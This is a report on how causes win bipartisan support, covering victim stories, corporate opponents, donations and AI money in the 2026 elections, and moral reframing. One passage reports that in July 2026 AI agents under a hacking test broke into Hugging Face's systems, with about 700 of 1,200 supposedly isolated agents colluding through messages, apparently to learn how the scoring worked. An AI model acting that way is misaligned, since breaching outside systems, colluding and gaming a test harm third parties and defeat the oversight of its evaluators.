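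The closest comparison to the nuclear freeze is the drinking age. Nearly as many Americans wanted a freeze as wanted a uniform drinking age of 21, and at the start of 1984 Reagan opposed both the freeze and the federal drinking age bill. He dropped his opposition to the bill because he only had to compromise somewhat on states' rights, whereas accepting the freeze would have meant abandoning the military build-up he had campaigned on.

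## Does a cause need victims people can name?

Campaigners against drunk driving, opioids and unsafe websites could all name someone's child who had been harmed. Supporters of the nuclear freeze had no victims to name, because the war they wanted to prevent had not happened. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk have the same difficulty.

In a 1968 essay quoted in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. Strangers would flood the post office with small donations. But if hospitals in Massachusetts decayed for lack of a sales tax, and slightly more patients died as a result, few people would cry or give anything. The girl is an identified life, whereas the patients are statistical lives because nobody can say which of them will die.

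A victim can be identified without being named. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, the philosopher Norman Daniels counts an injured stranger in a wrecked car as identified, while a person who will crash tomorrow is a statistical victim until the crash happens. Schelling did not think it irrational to treat identified and statistical victims differently. According to the economist Robert Frank, quoted by Econlib, Schelling held that abandoning a miner known to be trapped is very different from declining to pay for a highway guardrail, even if the guardrail would save a life every year.

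### Do people give more to one child?

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give or do more for one named person than for a number of unnamed people. The best-known test of it is in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Another gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. A third contained both. The 159 participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, $1.14 after reading the statistics and $1.43 after reading both.

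In an earlier experiment with 121 people, participants gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. Other participants, who first read a short lesson about the effect, gave much less to Rokia ($1.36) and hardly any more in response to the statistics ($1.26).

Only one of the letters had a face and a story, so they differed in more than identification. Small and Loewenstein had tried to isolate the effect of identification in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003). They asked for donations towards a house for a needy family, and told some people that the charity had already chosen the family and others that it would choose later. Nobody learned who the family was, but people gave more when it had already been chosen.

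Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked 247 students in Jerusalem what they would give towards a drug for one dying child or for eight. Students told nothing about the single child offered 47 shekels on average, while those given the child's age, name and picture offered 84. For eight children, the same details made almost no difference (44 shekels without them, 43 with them). The data were noisy, though. Students told only the single child's age offered 26 shekels, less than those told nothing, with no obvious explanation except chance.

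Later research has cast doubt on these results. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means identification accounted for about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in helping. The effect seemed reliable mainly in narrow conditions, such as a request for money for a photographed child who was poor and not to blame for it. When Maximilian Maier and two colleagues reanalysed the same studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the correlation fell to 0.002.

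Maier's team also repeated two of the Rokia experiments with about 1,000 people, after registering their plan. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as a failed replication with an estimated effect of zero. The donations were hypothetical, whereas participants in the original experiments gave real money, so the effect may still exist when money is at stake. Another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans and again found no benefit from identifying the child. Those donations were hypothetical too, and many people offered the maximum of $5, which could have hidden a difference.

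The surviving evidence is mostly about the number of victims. The Americans in that last experiment offered about as much for one child as for eight. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, concludes that people help less as the group of victims grows, although the same publication bias may have inflated this result. The Americans in the experiment also offered less for children described as Russian than for those described as American. The victim's nationality seems to have mattered more than her name, much as race did in the experiments on opioid treatment.

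### What a victim can do for a campaign

A named victim may help a campaign win a law by attracting attention, by supplying a witness whom neither party wants to attack, or by showing who was at fault. The donation experiments are evidence only about attention, and only partly, because they measure what people give once they are already reading an appeal, while a campaign's usual problem is getting anyone to read one. The television cameras that came to hearings on drunk driving after Cari Lightner's death are more relevant evidence, though this is only one case.

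No donation experiment tests whether victims make good witnesses. The case histories suggest that a bereaved parent makes it politically risky to oppose a bill openly but does much less to prevent delay. Senators of both parties competed to champion the parents who campaigned for KOSA, but House leaders let the bill lapse without attacking any of the parents.

Small and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, and punished them more. This may help explain why the Sacklers attracted more anger than the pharmaceutical industry as a whole. But participants in such a study know who did wrong, whereas a campaign often has to establish it. One family's story can do this by revealing a particular failure. The driver who killed Cari Lightner, for example, had recently been arrested for another drunken crash. Such a story can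 also mislead, because one death may have several causes and may not be typical.

The histories are biased towards causes that succeeded, so they leave out the many forgotten campaigns that grieving parents must have started. The ADA passed without any one victim at its centre, and many of its witnesses were ordinary disabled people describing their own lives.

### When the victims become partisan

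People can sympathise with victims without supporting what they ask for. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Some of the parents lobbied senators for wider background checks on gun buyers, which about nine in ten Americans supported in polls. In April 2013 the proposal got 54 of the 60 votes it needed, and only four Republicans voted for it. Rand Paul said that President Obama had used some of the families as "props", which let him criticise the campaign without criticising the parents. The broadcaster Alex Jones told his audience that the massacre was a hoax, for which courts later ordered him to pay the families more than $1 billion.

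After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, the victims' families at first acted together. They asked the state's Republican legislature to pass a law that raised the age for buying rifles to 21 and paid for armed school staff. Governor Rick Scott, also a Republican, signed it within a month of the shooting. The families later divided. Andrew Pollack and Fred Guttenberg each lost a daughter in the shooting, but in 2020 Pollack spoke at the Republican convention while Guttenberg supported Joe Biden.

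Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2020) studied state gun laws from 1989 to 2014. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15 percent more gun bills. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions rose by 75 percent. Where Democrats controlled it, the researchers found no significant change in the laws passed. So the victims drew attention to gun policy, but how the laws changed depended on the party in power.

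Researchers disagree about how mass shootings affect voters' views on gun control. Benjamin Newman and Todd Hartman found that people living near mass shootings became more supportive of gun control, whatever their party. David Barney and Brian Schaffner re-examined the question and found that Democrats became more supportive and Republicans less so.

The parties had taken sides on guns long before Sandy Hook, which is probably the main difference from drunk driving. Even so, after the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators voted for a modest federal law that tightened checks on buyers under 21 and funded mental health care. Victims can probably help a cause become bipartisan before the parties divide over it, but they are much less able to reunite the parties afterwards.

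### The ozone layer, a cause without named victims

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break up in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. But no patient could show that CFCs had caused her own tumour, so scientists could only estimate the number of victims, not identify them.

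Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. Ronald Reagan's administration had helped negotiate the treaty, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0 on March 14, 1988. Only 17 senators did not vote, so most Republican senators must have voted yes.

Three things seem to have done the work that victims do elsewhere.

- **A measurement.** In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Satellite maps then made the loss visible as a "hole". Scientists were still arguing about its cause when negotiators finished the treaty, but by the time the Senate voted, research flights had tied it to chlorine.
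- **A personal risk.** The Environmental Protection Agency projected more than three million additional deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2075 if CFC use kept growing. When newspapers reported that Reagan's interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred hats, sunglasses and sunscreen to a treaty, he became a national joke. Reagan himself had skin cancers removed from his nose in 1985 and 1987.
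- **A substitute.** DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell replacements for CFCs, and in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, which would also bind its foreign competitors. Ten days after the Senate vote, it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

We can't tell from one case which of these mattered most, and Reagan's support also gave Republicans a cue from their own leader. The comparison with climate change suggests that the substitute mattered most. Climate scientists also had measurements and could describe personal risks, but in the 1990s nobody could sell a cheap replacement for coal and oil.

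The treaty later became a subject of party conflict. In 1995 some House Republicans tried and failed to repeal or delay the American ban on CFCs. In 2022 the Senate approved a treaty amendment limiting hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but turned out to warm the climate. Industry supported the amendment, and again had substitutes to sell. The vote was 69 to 27. All 27 opponents were Republicans, but 21 Republicans voted yes.

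### Victims and incidents in AI

Present harms from AI already have named victims, including the teenagers whose parents sued chatbot companies and Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. A writer from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, argued in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that AI still lacked the human stories and the triggering disaster that movements need. The article credits Williams's arrest with forcing cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but San Francisco's ban came in 2019 and the arrest in 2020. Williams's lawsuit did win limits on how Detroit's police use the software.

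These victims help build support for rules that would have protected them, such as a law requiring chatbots to respond to suicidal messages. But that law would do little to stop a more powerful system from escaping human control, and nobody has yet lost a child because a system escaped.

An invented victim may be a partial substitute for a real one. Tabi Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, wrote two versions of several short stories about AI risks, one about an individual victim and one with statistics. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story. All the stories raised concern about AI, but those with individual victims raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only hypothetical one. The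 study measured concern just after reading, and that concern may fade. It did not measure support for any law. The failed replications of the donation experiments are another reason to repeat this one.

Real incidents are the other candidate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. To METR, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

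*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which participants turned a dial to rate messages about AI as they heard them. In late July, Engagious supported its case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. More details of the Hugging Face break-in came out before the August round, and Engagious replaced the warnings with that story, which most participants had not heard. Many were horrified, and conservatives as well as liberals now found catastrophic risk plausible.

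This evidence is only suggestive. Engagious gives no figures, had no control group, and changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an open acknowledgement that the risk sounds like science fiction. In the first round, participants supported all six of the firm's proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the story seems to have changed what people believed about the risk more than which rules they wanted. One of those rules would require a "kill switch" for AI, a term that opponents of MADD's car technology use to disparage it.

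Fault is clearer in the Hugging Face incident than in a bereaved family's story, since everyone knows whose agents were involved. But the incident draws less attention, given that few participants had heard of it weeks later. It also has no obvious witness. The people best able to explain it work for AI companies or evaluate their systems, and the industry's most famous names had not persuaded the conservatives in the first round.

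A single incident also differs from the ozone hole, which scientists could measure again every spring. A company can say it has fixed the fault behind one break-in, but that claim is harder to make when a published count of incidents keeps rising. One of the rules Engagious tested would require AI companies to report worrying incidents, and those reports could supply such a count.

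## Does a shared corporate opponent keep a cause bipartisan?

This section tests whether blaming a company lets left and right join a cause without blaming each other. Campaigners who want to stop a harm have to say who caused it, and in American politics they often blame the other side. A conservative may blame overdoses on open borders and a liberal may blame them on poor health care, but both could blame Purdue Pharma. This matters for AI safety because an AI incident usually has a company behind it, even though it may have no victim whom people can name.

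A shared corporate opponent seems to keep a cause bipartisan only under certain conditions. The harm has to reach both Republican and Democratic areas, so that officials of both parties hear from people it has hurt. Campaigners need evidence that the company knew of the danger and hid it, or its defenders can say that customers knew what they were buying. The industry also can't be firmly allied with one party, because that party's politicians would treat an attack on the industry as an attack on themselves.

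### Tobacco, oil and guns

Opioid makers met all three conditions, and tobacco companies did too, at least at first. Cigarettes killed people in every state. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Leaked papers soon showed that a lawyer for one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, had called it "an addictive drug" in 1963. At the time of the hearing, the companies still divided their political contributions between the parties. *Shifting Allegiances* found that in California, Republicans received 41 percent of the industry's contributions in 1991–92 and 56 percent in the cycle that began in 1995. State attorneys general of both parties sued, and the companies settled in 1998.

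Climate change also harms both Republican and Democratic areas, and there is evidence of concealment. Exxon's scientists projected global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly questioned the science for years. (Exxon denies misleading anyone.) Yet the attorneys general who have sued oil companies over climate change are nearly all Democrats, and in 2024, 19 Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to stop several of the suits, which it refused to do.

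Gun makers had defenders among their customers. In the late 1990s about 30 cities and counties sued them, copying the tobacco cases. When Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration in 2000 to change how it designed and sold guns, gun owners boycotted the company and its sales collapsed. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most such suits. The industry still had some support among Democrats, 14 of whom joined nearly all Republican senators in voting for the law.

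A cause can also stay bipartisan without a corporate opponent. MADD's early campaign blamed drivers rather than brewers, the disability groups negotiated with businesses, and the campaign against trafficking faced no trade association. A company to blame is most useful when the parties would otherwise blame each other or the victims.

### Which party the industries paid

Donations are a rough measure of whether an industry has a settled ally. The table's tobacco figures come from *Tobacco Industry Gave More Than $9.4…* and *Tobacco Company Political Action Committee (PAC) Contributions to Federal Candidates*, both published by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health advocacy group. The oil and gas figures come from Kirk's *The Fossil Fuel Industry Spent $219 Million to Elect Trump and Republicans* and from Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence.

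| Industry | What the figure counts | Republican share |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Unlimited donations to the national parties, which Congress banned in 2002 | 80% in 2001–02 |
| Tobacco | Company committees' gifts to federal candidates | 76% in 2005–06, 86% in 2015–16, 74% in 2019–20 |
| Oil and gas | Contributions from committees and individuals | 66% in 1992, about 80% in 2022, 88% in 2024 |

Tobacco and oil look much alike on this measure, though the 2024 figure for oil covers only money that went to winning candidates. The two industries fared differently in politics. In 2009, about 72 percent of donations from tobacco political committees were going to Republicans, but the Senate voted 79 to 17 to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. At least 20 of the 40 Republican senators voted in favour. Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, supported the law, while smaller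 competitors complained that it would protect Philip Morris's lead.

A high Republican share therefore doesn't mean that Republicans will always defend an industry. The number of voters who would defend it may matter more. Oil companies employ people in many Republican states, and gun owners see a threat to gun makers as a threat to themselves. Most smokers, by contrast, say in surveys that they want to quit. Industry money may also be a result of political support more than a cause of it. Kirk cites a 2019 study which found that oil and gas companies tended to reward legislators who had already voted their way.

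### Technology companies change sides

There seems to be no comparable series for technology, but the available figures suggest that the industry's leaders moved quickly toward Republicans. According to the commentator Joel Kotkin, Silicon Valley gave Hillary Clinton 60 times as much as it gave Donald Trump in 2016. In 2022 employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta gave a larger share to conservatives than in the previous two elections, though The Information's *Follow the Money* called the increase slight. By 2024 many of the richest owners and investors were backing Trump, while workers at Meta, Alphabet and Apple still overwhelmingly supported Democrats, according to the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* counts at least $653 million that the industry has spent to win favour with Trump and Republicans.

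FlowingData (2025), summarising a Washington Post analysis of the 100 richest Americans' donations, gives the owners' reasons. They resented the Biden administration's criticism and policing of their industry, and Trump courted them by embracing cryptocurrency and promising to limit AI regulation.

Republicans and Democrats had both distrusted technology companies before this, but for different reasons. Many Republicans thought the companies were run by liberals who suppressed conservative opinions, especially after Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021. Democrats were more worried about monopoly, false information and, increasingly, the political power of a few very rich men. These different complaints could still support the same lawsuit. Trump's Justice Department sued Google in 2020 for monopolising internet search, and Biden's continued the case and won it in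 2024.

A shared corporate opponent was much less useful for writing a law. In 2020 Trump and Biden each called for repealing Section 230's protection for websites. Trump wanted platforms to take down fewer posts, and Biden wanted them to take down more falsehoods. By the end of Biden's term Congress had not agreed on a replacement.

Some AI companies' reputations now differ by party as well. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of well-known companies each year. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, Axios reports. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, although the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the same poll, 44 percent of Republicans and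 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

AI money entered the 2026 elections mainly through two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its largest donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. Andreessen and Horowitz's venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network announced it had raised more than $140 million. But by July its three super PACs had reported only about $76 million,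 according to Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending.

Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. Each received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

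Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has the same design. Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead it. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, and its Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

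Guardrails Alliance, a third group, started in June 2026 with money from AI company employees and unions of teachers and professors. It campaigns against candidates the industry supports and says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

The separate arms let each network appeal to both parties' voters. Wieder's *'I got crushed'* describes one advertisement that quoted Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and another that commended Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the super PACs ran advertisements in Texas that did not mention AI. The networks backed candidates from both parties, but advertisements like these gave voters no argument about AI that both parties could share.

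### The Bores primary

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on the safety of advanced AI. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's network spent just over $8 million opposing him, and Public First's network spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 39 percent to 35 percent.

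The race was a weak test of AI money. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The governor and the retiring congressman supported him, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to HR NEWS (2026). Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him famous as the industry's enemy.

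The victory also cost the winning network future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again.

The Bores race also distorts the totals by party. By July Public First's network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans, but nearly all the Democratic money had gone to Bores. In other races it had spent more on Republicans than on Democrats. Leading the Future's network had spent $8 million opposing Democrats, roughly what it spent against Bores alone, and nothing opposing Republicans.

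### Why the totals differ

News organisations published very different totals for the whole campaign. CNBC counted about $78.5 million in spending on federal candidates in filings up to October 20, 74 percent of it in primaries, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. TechCrunch's figure of $27.4 million covers only Leading the Future's spending in primaries (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Bloomberg published much higher figures after the election, and its figure for Public First came from the group itself.

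| Tally | Period and scope | Industry side | Safeguards side |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch, in UA.News | Leading the Future, primaries only | $27.4 million | Not counted |
| CNBC, in UA.News | Federal candidates, to October 20 | About $34 million | About $39 million |
| Gage | Federal election records, to November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | The two networks, reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |

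The figures for primary spending agree fairly well, since CNBC put Leading the Future's at about $26 million. CNBC's figures for the two sides add up to about $73 million, so its total of $78.5 million must include something missing from the summary. Gage's figure for the industry is lower than CNBC's even though it is more recent, perhaps because the records were incomplete. They showed $3.2 million for one Senate candidate, while the press reported $4.8 million.

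Bloomberg's totals probably include spending that the other tallies exclude. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on a state race, on Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. The groups appear to have spent between $70 million and $80 million on recorded efforts to elect or defeat federal candidates. If the two networks' own accounts are right, they spent more than $115 million altogether.

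### Who won and who lost

By Bloomberg's count, Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won and two were in races still undecided, while 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won. These success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

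Leading the Future lost the races where it took risks in November. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Its affiliate American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost.

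Public First's results depended largely on party. The Democrats it backed won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while most of its Republicans in close races lost. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's money supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First's supported the Republican, Scott Singer, so a voter angry at AI money had no obvious choice. Moskowitz won, in line with the national swing to the Democrats.

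Guardrails Alliance and an allied group, Tomorrow Together, claimed that all 11 of their targets lost. That total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him, so 10 people lost. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

### Did voters reject AI money or Republicans?

Hostility to AI money may cross party lines. Common Dreams reports a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters of respondents, and about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from AI super PACs. The sponsors were Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and Guardrails Action, the sister organisation of Guardrails Alliance, so they had an interest in this result. Respondents could also say "less likely" without giving anything up.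 In an election, a Republican who dislikes AI money still has to choose between a Republican who took it and a Democrat, and voters can't tell who paid for the advertisements from the names on them.

Votes on data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, are better evidence because they had consequences and carried no party labels. On midterm election day, voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures in ten states. But these measures tested opinion of a nearby building, and people may oppose one because of electricity bills without having any view on AI safety. Another piece of evidence is that Donalds, after the industry had spent heavily on him, came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

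*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) supports a second reading, in which Democrats have made the industry their own target. It reports that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used unease about data centres to unseat Republicans. Edward Markey promised many subpoenas for technology executives. The industry had encouraged this with its political spending. Andreessen and Horowitz spent $116 million over the election cycle, mostly on Republicans.

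Neither reading is needed to explain the Republican losses. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. AI money did badly in November, but so did most money spent on Republicans. The main super PAC for Senate Republicans spent over $558 million and lost its five most expensive races.

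The two readings are compatible if one describes voters and the other politicians. Voters of both parties dislike the industry's influence, but Democratic candidates have been quicker to campaign against it and Republican leaders have been closer to its donors. The nuclear freeze was in a similar position in 1983, when voters in both parties still supported it but politicians had begun to divide along party lines. But AI companies' alliance with Republicans is newer than the oil industry's and may be weaker. A trade group funded by Apple and Google began trying to repair relations with Democrats in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election*, 2025), and the companies have more reason to do so now that Democrats have won Congress.

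### When companies ask for rules

Some AI companies ask for regulation themselves, which makes AI different from tobacco and opioids. Anthropic pays for much of the campaign for stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also says it wants national standards, though it wants them to replace state laws. A divided industry can be an advantage for a cause, since Philip Morris and DuPont both helped pass regulation that they expected to survive better than their competitors would.

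But it gives campaigners a less convincing opponent. Citation Needed reports that critics of Anthropic suggest it is pushing policies that would benefit its own business. A politician who distrusts all AI companies can also dismiss Public First as one of them. It is also harder to accuse companies of concealment when their executives publicly predict that their products will eliminate jobs. Campaigners can still accuse a company of hiding a particular incident or test result, but they would need documents to prove it, as campaigners against the tobacco companies and Purdue did.

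## Which moral arguments reach both conservatives and liberals?

A company to blame gives left and right a common opponent, but campaigners still have to explain why the harm is wrong, and reasons that persuade liberals may not persuade conservatives. The best-known account of this difference is moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt developed with other psychologists. It sorts moral concerns into care for people who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity (or purity), the sense that some things are sacred and others contaminate. Haidt and others later added liberty. In surveys, liberals score higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity.

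Critics question how deep these differences go. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2019) surveyed the same people more than once and found that political views predicted later moral foundations better than the foundations predicted later political views. People may therefore pick up some of their moral language from their party. The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that people who call something impure usually think it hurts someone, which would make sanctity a form of care.

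### Arguing from the audience's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from the audience's values rather than one's own. Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, tested it on environmental issues. They coded 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces, and found that environmental arguments relied on harm and care more than any other moral foundation. They thought this might be one reason the environment moved liberals more than conservatives.

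They then recruited 308 Americans through Craigslist and gave each of them one of three texts. The first described the harm people do to nature, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren reef. The second described contamination, with pictures of smog, a person drinking dirty water and a forest full of rubbish. The third was a history of neckties.

Conservatives who read about contamination scored 0.60 points higher on a short scale of environmental attitudes than those who read about harm, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Liberals and conservatives who read the contamination text had almost the same environmental attitudes, though they still differed somewhat in their belief in global warming. Liberals scored about the same whichever text they read.

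These "conservatives" were barely right of centre. The sample leaned left, and the estimates are for someone one standard deviation to the right of its average, which is about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative).

Feinberg and Willer (2015) extended the method to other disputes, such as by defending same-sex marriage to conservatives as patriotic. When they asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, fewer than one in ten used values that conservatives hold more strongly. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Voelkel and Feinberg) found that conservatives supported Donald Trump less in 2016 after reading a case against him based on loyalty than after reading one based on fairness.

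### Replications and failures

Other researchers have had mixed success. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment in which 705 American adults received either an environmental message that appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, or an ordinary environmental message. None of the three appeals narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than the ordinary message did. Most people in a pilot study had correctly identified the value behind each appeal, so the wording was probably clear enough. But the messages were short, and an ordinary environmental message is a stricter comparison than a message about neckties.

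*The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) reports two studies that checked the results of *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, a 2016 experiment that appealed to patriotism and civic duty. The conservative wording did not bring liberals and conservatives closer together in either study.

The best evidence in favour is a much larger experiment, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 climate messages or to none. One message urged people to keep America's "sacred natural monuments" pure and asked them to write about the idea. It produced an overall increase of 6 percentage points in a combined measure of real donations and promises to leave banks that fund fossil fuels. Among Republicans the increase was 7 points (95 percent range,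 2 to 11), while most other messages had little effect on them. A separate patriotic message raised the odds that people wrote to their representatives by 27 percent, the most of any message.

Feinberg and Willer co-wrote the megastudy with many others, so it isn't a fully independent check. The purity message also included national pride and a writing exercise, and either may have contributed to the effect. There is little evidence on how long the effect lasts. Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter responded, too few to show whether any effect remained.

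Campaigners may also misjudge what conservatives value. *Red, blue, and morally alike*, a preprint by Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 3,455 people, in which most liberals and most conservatives put care and compassion first. Matching a climate message to each person's top value helped modestly across the political spectrum, but messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. An activist who writes about purity for every conservative audience could therefore do worse than one who describes who gets hurt.

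### Shared and parallel arguments in earlier causes

The table classifies the main arguments for four of the earlier causes. It rests on the histories of the campaigns, not on experiments.

| Cause | Argument aimed more at conservatives | Argument aimed more at liberals | Argument both sides used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driving | Punish criminals and respect victims' rights | Protect public health | Drunk drivers kill children |
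| Disability | Independence, work and lower spending on benefits | Civil rights | Disabled people deserve an equal chance |
| Trafficking | Prostitution offends God-given dignity | Prostitution is men's violence against women | Trafficking is slavery |
| Children online | Parents' authority and protection from sexual material | Mental health and corporate responsibility | Companies should not harm children |

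The arguments in the last column mostly appeal to care and fairness, which fits the finding that people across the political spectrum put care first. Each cause also had parallel arguments, which gave conservatives and liberals separate reasons to support the same law. These let a coalition form without agreement on deeper questions, but politicians and reporters hear both sides' arguments.

A bill can often keep bipartisan support even when one of its backers describes it in moral terms that others avoid. Tom Harkin called the ADA an emancipation proclamation for disabled people, although Reagan's appointees had avoided the language of civil rights for fear of putting off conservatives. Most Republican senators still voted for the bill. They could disagree with Harkin's description and still support requirements such as wheelchair ramps, because his words did not change what the bill required.

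A bill can lose bipartisan support when one side seems to want to use it for something the other side opposes. LGBTQ groups feared this about KOSA, and the Heritage Foundation's remark about "trans content" gave them grounds. Both sides argued for protecting children, but they disagreed about what children needed protection from. The sponsors won back several of these groups only by changing the bill, so a better-worded argument would probably not have been enough.

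Campaigners may also dislike using arguments they don't believe. In *Willingness to use moral reframing*, 73 percent of participants chose a morally reframed message over one that was not reframed, usually because they expected it to be more persuasive. Yet participants overall felt that the message without reframing fitted better with their integrity. A coalition can avoid this problem by having each group make the argument it believes, as the evangelicals and feminists did when they wrote separate letters about trafficking.

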